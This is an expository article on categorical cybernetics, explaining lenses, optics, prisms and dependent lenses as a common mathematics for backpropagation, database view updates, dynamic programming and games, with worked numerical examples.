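# Lenses, optics and categorical cybernetics as a theory of feedback and learning

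## What categorical cybernetics is and the mathematics it needs

Categorical cybernetics is a research programme in applied mathematics. It uses category theory, the mathematical study of how processes and structures compose, to describe learning systems, controllers and players of games. Its central object is the parametrised optic, a process that runs forwards, receives a response passed backwards, and has a port through which something else steers it.

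The programme rests on a resemblance between feedback processes taught in separate university departments. A layer of a neural network computes a result from its input numbers and passes it to the next layer. A correction then comes back, which the layer uses to change its own settings and to compute a correction for the layer before. A household planning its savings moves from this year's bank balance to next year's, and an estimate of how much next year's balance will be worth to it comes back. If this year's spending brings 30 units of satisfaction, next year's balance is worth 200, and the household discounts the future by a tenth, then today's balance is worth 30 + 0.9 × 200 = 210. The household can compare this figure with the value under another spending rule. A player in a game makes a move, the rules and the other players' moves help determine the payoff, and the player either keeps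 the move or prefers a different one. Jules Hedges, who named the programme, takes the neural network as the model case. In the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, he says a key idea is that many other processes in control and strategy have a lot in common with backpropagation, the standard way of computing corrections in a neural network, "once you take the right perspective".

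The network, the savings plan and the game differ in both their feedback and how they adjust to it, so it is fair to ask how much they have in common. The feedback is a derivative in the network, a total of present and future satisfaction in the savings plan, and a payoff in the game. The network adjusts by taking a small numerical step, but *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) points out that game theory classically treats players as perfect optimisers who reason about what would have happened had they moved differently.

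### The name and the dates

The word "cybernetics" is much older than the programme. Norbert Wiener took it from the Greek for a steersman and used it in the title of his 1948 book on control and communication in animals and machines. In the same year the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished his homeostat, a machine made of four coupled electrical units, each with a magnet on top. If someone pushed a magnet off centre, the machine changed its own configuration until the disturbance died away. Both men studied circular causation, in which an action changes the surroundings and that change becomes an input to the next action. Hedges recalls that the field then went through a hype cycle in the 1960s and 1970s, claimed too much and fell apart, but he still wants to use the word, partly because it is "just too cool to not use".

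Hedges and his colleagues use the word "cybernetics" more narrowly than Wiener did. Hedges defines it as "the control theory of complex systems". Capucci (2022), in *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics*, defines it as the study of systems with control mechanisms and interactive feedback, and gives a model in training and a strategic game as examples. In practice, the work concentrates on a small set of tools that Hedges describes as having a family resemblance to open games, which are games that a modeller can build from smaller pieces. Capucci and colleagues acknowledge in the founding paper that the mathematics of parametrised optics has no feedback mechanism of its own, so they have to add one, differently for learners and for games.

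The programme has several origins. Hedges discussed the planning case with Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn around 2016. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, then proved that gradient descent respects the way a network is put together, and noticed that their learners resembled open games. Hedges proposed the name in a 2019 blog post, after several years of work on compositional game theory, as Capucci (2023) recounts in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*. St. Clere Smithe (2021), in *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, soon used the name for models from computational neuroscience and statistical learning. The founding paper by Capucci and colleagues also dates from 2021. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto then turned to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Value Iteration is Optic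 Composition* (2022) treated planning with a known model of the world, and *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) treated learning without one. Most recently, Spivak (2026), in *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, gave one notation for both gradient-based learning and the mechanics of particles and springs.

### Categories, functors and diagrams

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow f from A to B and an arrow g from B to C compose to an arrow g∘f from A to C. Composition is associative, so the bracketing of a long chain makes no difference. Every object also has an identity arrow, and composing another arrow with it leaves that arrow unchanged. In a kitchen, for example, the objects are kinds of food and the arrows are procedures. Kneading goes from flour and water to dough, baking goes from dough to bread, and doing one after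 the other goes from flour and water to bread. The identity arrow on dough is leaving it alone. Two arrows compose only if the first ends where the second starts, so kneading cannot be followed by a procedure that starts from soup. For neural networks, the relevant category has the spaces ℝⁿ of lists of n real numbers as objects and the smooth functions between them as arrows.

A functor maps one category to another while preserving identities and composition, so F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). For example, cooking time is a functor if each procedure is sent to the number of minutes it takes and numbers are composed by adding them. Kneading for 15 minutes and then baking for 40 takes 55 minutes, and doing nothing takes 0. Average temperature is not functorial, because the averages of two stages don't determine the average of the whole. Ten minutes at 20 degrees followed by forty at 220 average 180 degrees,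 but forty at 20 followed by ten at 220 average 60. Calling something functorial is therefore a claim that can be false. It means that the answer for the whole can be computed from the answers for the parts and how the parts are joined.

In a monoidal category, objects and processes can also be placed side by side. The process f ⊗ h is "f and h in parallel", and a unit object I stands for nothing, so an arrow out of I supplies something without needing an input. Monoidal categories obey an interchange law, under which two sequences run in parallel are the same process as two parallel stages run in sequence. Elapsed time does not respect this law. Suppose one cook does a one-hour job and then a three-hour job, while another cook at a separate counter does a three-hour job and then a one-hour job. Each sequence takes 4 hours, so the two sequences in parallel take 4. But each parallel stage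 lasts as long as its slower job, so the two stages in sequence take 3 + 3 = 6. Cook-hours do respect the law, since they total 8 either way. A quantity can therefore add up correctly for processes in sequence and still break the interchange law when processes also run in parallel.

String diagrams are the notation for these processes. A box stands for a process, and a wire for the kind of thing that passes along it. *Relational Composition of Physical Systems* (2023) explains that the notation needs two dimensions because a monoidal category has two kinds of composition, and ordinary algebra, written along a line, has room for only one. Drawing also builds some of the equations into the picture. If the two cooks are drawn as two rows of two boxes, the interchange law means only that reading by rows and reading by columns describe the same picture. More generally, *Monoidal computer III*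 (2017) states that the algebraic laws of monoidal categories correspond precisely to geometric laws of the diagrams. In *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) describe their diagrams as a completely formal syntax. They follow a convention that recurs throughout the field, with data on horizontal wires and the parameters that steer a process on vertical ones.

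A cartesian category is a monoidal category in which anything can be copied and discarded, and in which every process satisfies two conditions. Running a process and then copying its result must equal copying its input and running the process on each copy, and running a process and then discarding its result must equal discarding its input. Deterministic functions satisfy both conditions. Random processes fail the first: if you toss a coin and copy the result, the two copies agree, but if you copy the instruction "toss a coin" and two people follow it, their results differ half the time. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) therefore treats categories with copying and deleting separately from cartesian ones. Lenses, the simpler kind of forward-and-backward process used in categorical cybernetics, assume a cartesian category, while optics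 carry an explicit memory instead and so can also model random processes.

### Gradients, losses and backpropagation

A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, and training tries to make it small. The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each adjustable parameter. Gradient descent subtracts from each parameter its partial derivative times a small number, the learning rate. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss. Take two layers that each multiply by one parameter, y = p·x and then z = q·y, and the loss L = ½(z − t)² for a target t. With x = 2, p = 3, q = 0.5 and t = 1, the forward run gives y = 6, z = 3 and L = 2. On the way back, the layer with parameter q receives ∂L/∂z = z − t = 2. It computes ∂L/∂q = 2·y = 12, which is used to update q, and passes ∂L/∂y = 2·q = 1 to the layer before it, which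 computes ∂L/∂p = 1·x = 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, q falls to 0.38 and p to 2.98; the next forward run gives z ≈ 2.26, and the loss drops from 2 to about 0.80. Each layer used only its own derivative, the number that came back, and the input it had kept from the forward run, so neither needed a formula for the whole network. Where one value feeds two later steps, backpropagation adds the two numbers that come back.

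### Three claims

The programme's literature makes claims of three different strengths, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is that these systems can all be described in one form. Hedges listed the cases in a talk abstract, which survives in the Category Theory Zulip's *Introduction to Categorical Cybernetics*. They are derivatives, exact and approximate Bayesian inverses (which reason from an observation back to its probable cause), payoffs in games, values in control and reinforcement learning, updates of data, and updates of state machines. Anyone can check the claim for each case by writing down the forward and backward maps. It is harder to judge how much a successful fit shows. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto fitted dynamic programming, Monte Carlo methods, temporal difference learning and deep reinforcement learning into one scheme,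 and regard this as "strong evidence that this approach is a natural one". But such breadth can also be easy to achieve. In the simplest setting, sets and functions, any two functions with matching inputs and outputs make a lens, so the format by itself rules out very little. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) offers qualified support from outside. It describes the categorical literature as "in principle, the natural mathematical home" for its own framework, but sets that framework out in elementary terms to keep it accessible to researchers in control and reinforcement learning.

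Compositionality is the stronger claim that the form respects how a procedure is assembled from parts. Cruttwell and colleagues rightly list it separately from what they call uniformity. The average temperatures of the kitchen, for example, are uniform (one number for every procedure) but not compositional. The programme has theorems about compositionality. Fong and colleagues showed that turning two functions into learners by gradient descent and then joining the learners gives the same learning algorithm as joining the functions first and turning the result into a learner. Their theorem requires a fixed step size and an error function whose derivative satisfies an invertibility condition. It concerns only the update rule, which decomposes into rules for a network's layers, and does not establish whether training will converge, or how fast.

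The strongest claim, about agency, is that all this amounts to a general mathematics of goal-directed systems. Capucci and colleagues come close to it when they write that parametrised optics model "dynamical systems *steered* by one or more agents". The CyberCat Institute, a nonprofit that Hedges and others founded, now gives its mission as theory and software for governing systems that learn and make decisions, which presupposes that the mathematics can describe such systems to some extent. The programme's own papers give reasons for doubt. Fong and colleagues note that their definition of a learner does not require an update to improve anything. Lenses were first used to describe the updating of data, and few people would say that a database has goals. Spivak's notation covers both a neural network in training and a chain of particles on springs. For the same arrangement of particles,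 his model obeys a discrete wave equation if it stores positions and momenta, and a discrete heat equation if it stores only positions.

A form that also fits a heat equation cannot by itself distinguish a goal-directed system from any other. Capucci and colleagues could reply that they never meant it to, because a footnote in their paper locates agency in the model of a system rather than in the system itself. That reply is consistent, but they would be conceding a lot, because the theory would then be about systems that someone has chosen to describe as steered, and the mathematics cannot justify that choice.

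## Lenses: reading a part and writing back a change

A lens is a pair of maps. The forward map turns an input into an output. The backward map takes the same input and a response to the output, and produces a response to the input. Computer scientists developed the idea for databases, where the response is an edit, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

### The view-update problem

A database usually holds more than any one user needs, so people often work with a view, which is a table computed from the stored data. Editing a view is harder than reading it, because the stored data must change to match the edit, and there are usually several ways to change it.

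Bancilhon and Spyratos (1981), in *Update Semantics of Relational Views*, give the example of a table that lists each product's cost, sale price, profit and profit rate (profit divided by cost). The view shows only the costs, and the user cuts them all by 10 percent. Suppose that a product costs 100 and sells for 150. Its cost must fall to 90, but the edit leaves the other columns open:

| Held constant | Cost | Sale price | Profit | Profit rate |
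|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the edit) | 100 | 150 | 50 | 50% |
| Sale price | 90 | 150 | 60 | 67% |
| Profit | 90 | 140 | 50 | 56% |
| Profit rate | 90 | 135 | 45 | 50% |

All three results agree with the edited view. Bancilhon and Spyratos concluded that the view alone can't determine which one to choose, so the designer has to add a policy. They expressed the policy as a complement, a second view that together with the first determines the whole database. If f computes the view from a database state s, then g is a complement of f when no two states have the same pair (f(s), g(s)). To translate an edit, the system changes f(s), holds g(s) constant and looks for a state with the new pair. There is at most one such state, and if there is none, the system cannot carry out the edit under that policy. Suppose one table assigns employees to departments, another assigns managers to departments,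 and the view lists each employee's manager. If the table of managers is the complement, the user can replace one employee with another but cannot swap the managers. If the table of employees is the complement, the reverse is true.

They also proved that every systematic translation holds some complement constant if it meets three conditions. An edit that leaves the view unchanged must leave the database unchanged, two edits in a row must have the same effect as the combined edit, and users must always be able to cancel an edit by making another one. The last condition is the most debatable, and Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, pointed out that other reasonable translations become available without it.

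### Get, put and the three laws

The word "lens" comes from work on a program called Harmony, which synchronised data held in different formats, such as the bookmarks of two web browsers. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, designed a small programming language for it in which every expression defines two functions at once. With S for the set of possible sources and V for the set of possible views, they are:

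- get, from S to V, which reads the view out of the source;
- put, from S × V to S, which takes the old source and an edited view and returns a new source.

Three laws relate them:

- GetPut: put(s, get(s)) = s
- PutGet: get(put(s, v)) = v
- PutPut: put(put(s, v), v′) = put(s, v′)

A lens can read and update the city in a record that holds a name and a city. Its functions are get(name, city) = city and put((name, city), new city) = (name, new city). If the record is (Ada, London), putting London back leaves it unchanged, so GetPut holds. Putting Paris gives (Ada, Paris), and reading the city then gives Paris, so PutGet holds. Putting Paris and then Rome gives (Ada, Rome), the same as putting Rome directly, so PutPut holds. The same checks work for any name and cities.

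A different put can break any one of the three laws and still satisfy the other two. If put also resets the name to "unknown", the city still comes out right, but putting London back into (Ada, London) replaces Ada with "unknown". GetPut rules out such side effects. If put instead ignores the edit and returns the old record, putting London back changes nothing, but the view still shows London after the user enters Paris, which PutGet rules out.

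A lens can break PutPut alone if the record has a third field, a version number that goes up by one whenever an update changes the city. Changing London to Paris and then to Rome adds two to the number, while changing London directly to Rome adds one. The design is reasonable, since anyone who keeps a history of edits wants the intermediate changes to count. Foster and colleagues use nearly the same example. They call a lens "well behaved" if it satisfies GetPut and PutGet, and "very well behaved" if it also satisfies PutPut, but they do not require PutPut in their language because several useful constructions break it "for reasons that seem pragmatically unavoidable".

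PutPut is useful, however, because together with GetPut it guarantees that users can undo an edit, since put(put(s, v), get(s)) = put(s, get(s)) = s. They can't do this with the version number, because changing the city from London to Paris and back leaves a record that counts two more changes than the original. We can also recover the constant complement from the laws. Let r(s) = put(s, Rome), where Rome could be any fixed city. By PutPut, no later edit of the city changes r(s), so r is a constant complement. We can also recover the old source from r(s) and the view, because put(r(s), get(s)) = put(s, get(s)) = s. A source with a very well-behaved lens therefore amounts to a view plus a separate remainder, which is the name in the case of a record with a name and a city.

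Even together, the three laws do not determine put from get. *Categories of tagged lenses* (Wilson, 2026) gives a lens on pairs of numbers that reads the first number and, when it changes, scales the second in proportion: put((x, y), v) = (v, vy/x). Overwriting the first number and keeping the second unchanged also satisfies all three laws. For a cost of 100 and a price of 150, changing the cost to 90 gives (90, 150) by overwriting and (90, 135) by scaling. These are the policies of constant price and constant profit rate in the table above.

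### Four types and one composition rule

A database lens sends out a value, such as a city, and gets back a value of the same type. But in the household's savings plan, a bank balance goes forward and an estimate of satisfaction comes back. The general lens therefore has four types. Its forward map f goes from X to Y, and its backward map b goes from X × Y′ to X′, where Y′ contains the possible responses to an output and X′ the possible responses to an input. In a database lens, X′ = X and Y′ = Y. Gavranović's thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), records the name "bimorphic" for lenses that allow the forward and backward types to differ.

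Suppose a second lens has forward map g from Y to Z and backward map c from Y × Z′ to Y′. The composite of the two lenses has

- forward map: x ↦ g(f(x))
- backward map: (x, z′) ↦ b(x, c(f(x), z′))

A nested record shows why the backward map has to contain f(x). Let the source be (Ada, (12 High Street, London)), with one lens that reads the address and another that reads the city from the address. To change the city to Paris, the second lens needs the old address so that it can keep the street. But the composite backward map starts with only the whole record and "Paris", so it has to read the address out again, put Paris into it and then put the new address into the record. In general, c needs an element of Y, and the only way to make one from x is to run f.

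The forward pass had already computed f(x), so this is duplicated work. Gavranović's *Optics vs Lenses, Operationally* (2022) shows that a composite of three lenses runs forward maps six times where three would do. By the same pattern, a 100-layer network would need 5,050 runs instead of 100. Those figures assume that each backward map works out what it needs from the original input. If the chain is bracketed so that each layer is composed with everything after it, the backward pass can compute each intermediate value once and pass it on, which reduces the total to 199. Both bracketings give the same function because composition is associative, even though they take different amounts of computation.

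Every bracketing requires some recomputation, because a lens keeps only its input from the forward pass. *Space-time tradeoffs of lenses and optics via higher category theory* (2022) connects this with gradient checkpointing, a technique for training large networks that stores only some intermediate values and recomputes the rest. On that reading, lens composition is one compromise between time and memory, and optics allow others because their memory is explicit.

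### The derivative as a lens

For a smooth function f from lists of m numbers to lists of n numbers, the derivative at x is a table J_f(x) with n rows and m columns. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input. Transposing the table swaps its rows and columns, so that it accepts n numbers and returns m. This gives a lens with

- forward map: x ↦ f(x)
- backward map: (x, y′) ↦ J_f(x)ᵀ y′

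If y′ lists how sensitive the loss is to each output of f, the backward map returns how sensitive the loss is to each input. Take multiplication, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the point (3, 5). If the loss grows by 2 for each unit of the product, it grows by 5 × 2 = 10 for each unit of x₁ and by 3 × 2 = 6 for each unit of x₂.

Now compose the lenses of two smooth functions f and g. The composition formula gives the backward map

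J_f(x)ᵀ J_g(f(x))ᵀ z′ = (J_g(f(x)) J_f(x))ᵀ z′

and the chain rule states that J_g(f(x)) J_f(x) is the derivative of g∘f at x. So the composite of the two lenses is the lens of the composite function. With f(x) = x², g(y) = y³, x = 2 and z′ = 1, the forward pass gives 4 and then 64. On the way back, g contributes 3 × 4² = 48 and f contributes 2 × 2 × 48 = 192. Differentiating x⁶ directly gives 6 × 2⁵ = 192 as well. The f(x) in the formula is now the familiar point that the derivative of g has to be taken at f(x), not at x.

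The map sending each smooth function to its lens is a functor. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024) instead starts from an abstract functor into a category of lenses and derives the reverse chain rule from the fact that functors preserve composition. *A Fibrational Theory of First Order Differential Structures* (2024) also derives the rule from the way lenses compose.

### What the name means without the laws

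The derivative lens breaks all three database laws. The function f(x) = x² gives a lens with get(x) = x² and put(x, v) = 2xv. PutGet fails because put(3, 1) = 6, but get(6) = 36, not 1. GetPut fails because putting the unedited view back into 3 gives put(3, 9) = 54, not 3. PutPut fails because putting 1 into 3 twice gives put(6, 1) = 12, whereas putting it once gives 6.

But the calculation is a little unfair, because it only makes sense if we ignore what the numbers measure. Let x be the side of a square metal sheet in metres and f(x) its area. If the side is 3 metres and the metal is worth £1 per square metre, the backward map returns £6 per metre, the rate at which the sheet's value rises with its side. To check PutGet, we would have to treat £6 per metre as a length, square it and compare the result with £1 per square metre. nLab, an online encyclopaedia of category theory, says more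 generally that the laws no longer "type-check" once the forward and backward types are separate. Spivak works with curved spaces, where a point and a gradient at that point are plainly different kinds of object, so there is little temptation to compare them.

The two uses of the name therefore share the pattern of types and the composition formula, which are enough to prove some results. Composition is associative for databases and derivatives alike, because three lenses in a row have the backward map (x, w′) ↦ b(x, c(f(x), d(g(f(x)), w′))) whichever pair one composes first. This argument assumes that running f again gives the same answer, which may not hold for a random process. The undo guarantee and the constant complement depend on the three laws, so they do not carry over to neural networks.

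Other fields replace the database laws with their own conditions. Derivative lenses are additive: the response to y′ + y″ is the sum of the responses to y′ and to y″. Additivity lets backpropagation add the corrections when one value feeds two later steps, but it has no meaning for values such as cities, which can't be added. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) describes lenses with an exact forward map, an approximate forward map and a backward map. These lenses compose by the usual formula, with the approximate map supplying the intermediate value, but they must also satisfy two additional properties, which requires a proof that composites satisfy them too. In *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020), the backward map is a Bayesian inverse, and even when that inverse is exact, the lens satisfies the database laws only in a weak sense.

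Any two functions of the right types make a lens, but lenses describe how a quantity travels back through a chain only if composing them gives the correct value for the whole chain. Second derivatives do not meet this condition. Suppose each lens's backward map multiplies the response by f″(x) instead of f′(x). For x² followed by x³ at x = 2, composing the two lenses gives 2 × 24 = 48, while the second derivative of x⁶ at 2 is 480. The correct rule also needs the first derivatives of both functions, which these lenses do not pass along.

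## Optics: lenses with an explicit memory

A composite lens runs its first forward map again on the way back, which is harmless only if the second run gives the same result as the first. Suppose a machine tosses a coin and shows it to a player, who names a side and wins £10 if she is right. Since she can see the coin, she should win every time. We can model the machine as two lenses, one that tosses the coin and one that shows the result and later checks the player's answer against it. But the composite lens tosses the coin again to get the result for the check. Her answer matches the new toss only half the time, so she wins £5 on average instead of £10.

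Side effects cause similar trouble. If the first forward map sends a payment, the composite lens sends it twice. For quantum processes the definition fails outright, because no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state, so a lens can't both keep its input and pass it to the forward map. Riley (2018), in *Categories of Optics*, mentions that researchers in compositional game theory wanted a probabilistic version of lenses but that the right replacement was not yet clear. Optics avoid running the first forward map again by saving whatever the backward map will need.

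### Residuals and sliding

An optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) has three parts:

- a residual M, the type of the memory;
- a forward map l from X to M ⊗ Y, which produces a memory and an output;
- a backward map r from M ⊗ Y′ to X′, which turns the memory and a response into a response for the input.

In the coin game, the residual of the checking stage is the set {heads, tails}. Its forward map puts one copy of the toss result in memory and shows the other to the player. Its backward map compares her answer with the copy in memory, so the machine tosses the coin only once and she always wins.

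Composing an optic with residual M and a second optic with residual N gives an optic with residual M ⊗ N. The forward maps run in order, each adding its own memory, and then the backward maps run in reverse order, each using the memory from its forward map. Each map runs only once. The definition needs only sequential and parallel composition, so it works in any monoidal category. The memory and the output can also be correlated or, in the quantum case, entangled.

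The memory is private, so two optics can behave identically from the outside and still save different things. The definition treats them as equal if one can turn into the other by sliding a map between the two halves. Let l go from X to M ⊗ Y, let r go from N ⊗ Y′ to X′, and let s be a map from M to N. Then one can apply s to the memory before saving it or after retrieving it:

((s ⊗ Y)∘l, r) ~ (l, r∘(s ⊗ Y′))

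On the left the residual is N, and on the right it is M. Two triples are the same optic if a chain of such slides, in either direction, connects them. Category theorists write the resulting set of optics as a coend:

Optic((X, X′), (Y, Y′)) = ∫ᴹ C(X, M ⊗ Y) × C(M ⊗ Y′, X′)

Here C(A, B) is the set of arrows from A to B. The formula describes the collection of all pairs of a forward and a backward map, for every possible residual M, with any pairs connected by slides counted as one. The integral sign stands for this collecting and identifying, not for an area. Riley describes the residual as a kind of "scratch space" and points out that an optic has no canonical choice of residual.

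In a cartesian category, however, there is always a standard choice. A forward map from X to M × Y then amounts to two separate maps, m from X to M and f from X to Y. We can slide m to the backward half, which leaves an optic that saves the input itself:

- forward map: x ↦ (x, f(x))
- backward map: (x, y′) ↦ r(m(x), y′)

This is a lens, and Riley shows that optics and lenses coincide whenever the category is cartesian. Sliding also reduces each costate, an optic that ends a process, to a single map from X to X′.

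The argument fails at its first step for random processes. The forward map has to produce the memory and the output jointly, because their separate probabilities don't determine whether the two agree, as they must in the coin game.

### Two ways to store a derivative

The derivative of a function f gives two natural optics. One saves x and computes f′(x) when the response arrives. The other computes f′(x) on the way forward and saves that number. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, with a response of 2, they work as follows:

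| | Output | Memory | Work on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the input | 9 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Store the derivative | 9 | 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |

The map s in the sliding rule is f′. Applying it before saving gives the optic that stores the derivative, and applying it after retrieving gives the optic that stores the input, so the two optics are the same.

Different choices of what to save can require very different amounts of memory and computation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, saving the input takes 1,000 numbers, while saving the full table of derivatives takes a million. For eˣ, the derivative equals the output, so saving it takes no more memory than saving x and avoids computing the exponential twice. For f(x) = 3x, the derivative is always 3, so nothing needs to be saved. Computing the derivative early is wasted work if no response arrives, but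 it avoids repeated work if several responses arrive for the same input.

In a programming language, the forward map can also save a function. For x² at x = 3, it would return 9 together with the function "multiply by 6", which is later applied to the response. Riley calls this form a linear lens, and it requires a category with function types but not the ability to copy. In *Space-time tradeoffs of lenses and optics via higher category theory*, Gavranović suggests that many automatic differentiation libraries use functions this way because most languages can return a function, but few have the more advanced types needed to implement optics directly.

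### What the quotient hides

Gavranović's main complaint is that the definition of optics describes only their external behaviour, while programmers have to build them and choose the memory. If we compose two lenses with forward maps f from X to Y and g from Y to Z, and then turn the result into an optic, its residual is X and the backward pass runs f again. If we turn each lens into an optic first and then compose, the residual is X × Y and nothing runs twice. The slide x ↦ (x, f(x)) connects the two results, so they are equal as optics.

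The difference is large for a long chain, such as the 100-layer network mentioned earlier. A compromise is to split the network into ten blocks of ten layers and save only the input to each block. When the backward pass reaches a block, it recomputes the inputs to the block's other nine layers.

| | Runs of a layer's forward map | Most inputs in memory at once |
|---|---|---|
| Save every layer's input | 100 | 100 |
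| Save the input to each block of ten | 190 | 19 |
| Save only the network's input | 5,050 | 2 |

Using blocks is a simple form of gradient checkpointing. It requires 90 extra runs and cuts the number of stored inputs by about four fifths. That reduction can determine whether a network fits on a machine, but all three procedures are the same optic.

Gavranović solves this by keeping the triples separate and recording the slides between them. The result is a 2-category, a category that also has arrows between its arrows. A map s from M to N gives an arrow from one triple to another if applying s before saving turns the first forward map into the second, and applying s after retrieving turns the second backward map into the first. For derivatives, f′ gives an arrow from "store the input" to "store the derivative". Gavranović reads such an arrow as "can be optimised to", because it moves work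 from the backward pass to the forward pass, where it may be possible to simplify that work.

In the cartesian case, the version that stores the input has exactly one arrow to every other version of the same optic, since any other memory must be computable from the input. If we ignore the direction of the arrows and merge all the versions they connect, we get ordinary optics back. The translation from lenses to optics now preserves composition only up to an arrow, the slide x ↦ (x, f(x)) that separates recomputing f(x) from storing it. Gavranović conjectured that the usual equivalence of lenses and optics follows from a more general relationship between the two structures, but left the proof to future work.

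This answers the complaint that the theory can't distinguish the implementations, but it gives no way to choose between them. The arrow goes from storing the input to storing the derivative both for eˣ, where storing the derivative saves time and uses no extra memory, and for the layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs, where it uses a thousand times as much memory. A compiler would need a separate estimate of time and memory use.

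Capucci and colleagues suggested tracking residuals explicitly, as their framework does with parameters. Milewski later described "pre-optics", which treat residuals and parameters symmetrically. In a pre-optic, the memory that the forward map produces can differ from the memory that the backward map receives.

### Prisms and mixed optics

The ⊗ in the definition can also be the disjoint union +. A value of M + Y is then either a value of M or a value of Y, and the optic is called a prism. Suppose a shop's website checks that a card number is long enough before sending it to the bank. If the number is too short, the forward map produces an error, which belongs to M, and the bank receives no request. Otherwise the forward map produces a request to the bank, which belongs to Y. The backward map turns either the error or the bank's reply into a message for the customer.

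A prism produces either a residual or an output, while a lens produces both. When two prisms compose, their residuals form M + N, which records the stage at which the process stopped. Sliding also simplifies prisms. The website can turn an error into a message immediately, so a prism amounts to one map from X to X′ + Y and another from Y′ to X′. Prisms therefore model branching, and Capucci and colleagues suggest using them for control flow, the part of a program that determines which step comes next.

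Riley also extended the three database laws to optics in general. For prisms on sets, unlike for lenses, the third law follows from the other two, so the documentation of the Haskell "lens" library omits it.

Other combinations give other kinds of optic. A text may contain an address, which contains a street. Composing a prism with a lens gives access to the street if there is one, and programmers call this an affine traversal. A traversal reaches every item in a collection, such as the city in each of a list of addresses. In *Profunctor optics, a categorical update*, Clarke, Elkins and colleagues (2020) derive fifteen kinds of optic, several of them new, from one definition.

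Their definition covers mixed optics, in which the forward and backward maps can belong to different categories, C and D. The memory comes from a third category, which needs a way to combine with the objects of each:

∫ᴹ C(X, M • Y) × D(M • Y′, X′)

For example, the forward map might be an ordinary function while the backward map also writes to a log. Programmers had separately developed "monadic lenses" for such cases, and Clarke and colleagues show that these are mixed optics.

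Side effects need this extra care because they can break the interchange law. If one process prints "A" and another prints "B", the order matters even when neither uses the other's result. Sliding a map on the memory that prints something from the forward half to the backward half could therefore change the order of the printing. To prevent this, Riley allows only functions without side effects to act on the memory and slide between the halves. The forward and backward maps can still have side effects.

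### The profunctor representation

Programmers who use optics rarely write down a residual. Libraries for functional languages such as Haskell usually represent an optic as a function that turns operations on a part into operations on the whole. Each kind of operation is described by a profunctor. A profunctor P has, for each pair of types A and B, a collection P(A, B) whose elements can be treated like processes from A to B, because one can attach ordinary functions before and after them. In the simplest example, P(A, B) is the collection of functions from A to B.

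The profunctor also needs a rule for carrying memory along, which turns a member of P(A, B) into a member of P(M ⊗ A, M ⊗ B). A profunctor with a rule that satisfies some consistency conditions is a Tambara module. A profunctor optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) is a function from P(Y, Y′) to P(X, X′) that works the same way for every Tambara module P.

One such function can contain both get and put, as in the lens that reads and updates the city in the record (Ada, London). If P(A, B) consists of the functions from A to B, the optic turns a function on cities into a function on records. It turns the function that writes a city in capitals into one that changes the record to (Ada, LONDON). It turns the constant function that returns Paris into one that changes the record to (Ada, Paris), which is what put does. If P(A, B) instead consists of the functions from A to the set of cities, whatever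 B is, the optic turns the function that returns a city unchanged into one that reads the city out of a record, which is get.

An optic (M, l, r) gives a profunctor optic that turns any member of P(Y, Y′) into a member of P(X, X′) by using the rule to carry M along, then attaching l before it and r after it. Conversely, for fixed Y and Y′, the optics from (A, B) to (Y, Y′) form the members P(A, B) of a Tambara module P, and P(Y, Y′) contains the identity optic. Applying the profunctor optic to this identity gives a member of P(X, X′), which is an optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′). Because the profunctor optic works in the same way for every Tambara module, this one result determines all its other values.

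Riley traces the mathematics to Pastro and Street, who defined essentially the same category in 2008 while studying Tambara modules for a different purpose. Several researchers then worked out the equivalence with the programmers' version, and Clarke and colleagues extended it to mixed optics. Profunctor optics have the practical advantage of composing by ordinary function composition, even when one is a lens and the other a prism. The Haskell "lens" library mostly uses a close variant that works for fewer kinds of optic, a choice Riley attributes to efficiency and compatibility with older code.

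### Dependent lenses and polynomial functors

Optics remove the need for lenses to copy, but they still fix the type of the response in advance, and the possible responses often depend on the output. Suppose one step of a program removes the spaces from a formula, turning "a + b" into "a+b", and a later step reports an error at a particular character. The shortened formula has three characters, so the error can only be at position 1, 2 or 3. The backward map must turn this into a position in the five-character original, so an error at position 3 of "a+b" becomes an error at position 5 of "a + b". A blog post by the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics (CyberCat) uses parsing and reporting error locations as its main example of this kind of lens.

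An ordinary lens would need one type for all positions, such as the whole numbers, and its backward map would have to do something with an error at position 12 of a three-character formula. A dependent lens rules this case out. It has

- a forward map f from X to Y;
- for each x in X, a backward map from Y′(f(x)) to X′(x).

Y′(y) is the set of responses allowed after output y, and X′(x) is the set allowed after input x. If Y′(y) is the same for every y and X′(x) is the same for every x, the definition reduces to that of an ordinary lens. Curved spaces also require dependent lenses, because gradients at different points belong to different sets.

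Polynomials give a compact notation for such interfaces. Each output is a term, and the exponent is the number of possible responses to that output. An interface with two outputs, one allowing three responses and the other five, is t³ + t⁵. An interface with types Y and Y′ that do not depend on each other is the single term Y·tʸ′, where the exponent stands for Y′. As an operation on sets, t³ + t⁵ sends a set T to the set of all ways to choose one of the two outputs and assign an element of T to each of its responses. This operation is a polynomial functor, and maps between polynomial functors correspond exactly to dependent lenses. The notation can also describe machines that change state over time.

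This form also covers early stopping. If the card-checking website can produce an error that needs no reply from the bank, we add an output with exactly one possible response, which is the term t. So dependent lenses can express some branching for which optics need prisms.

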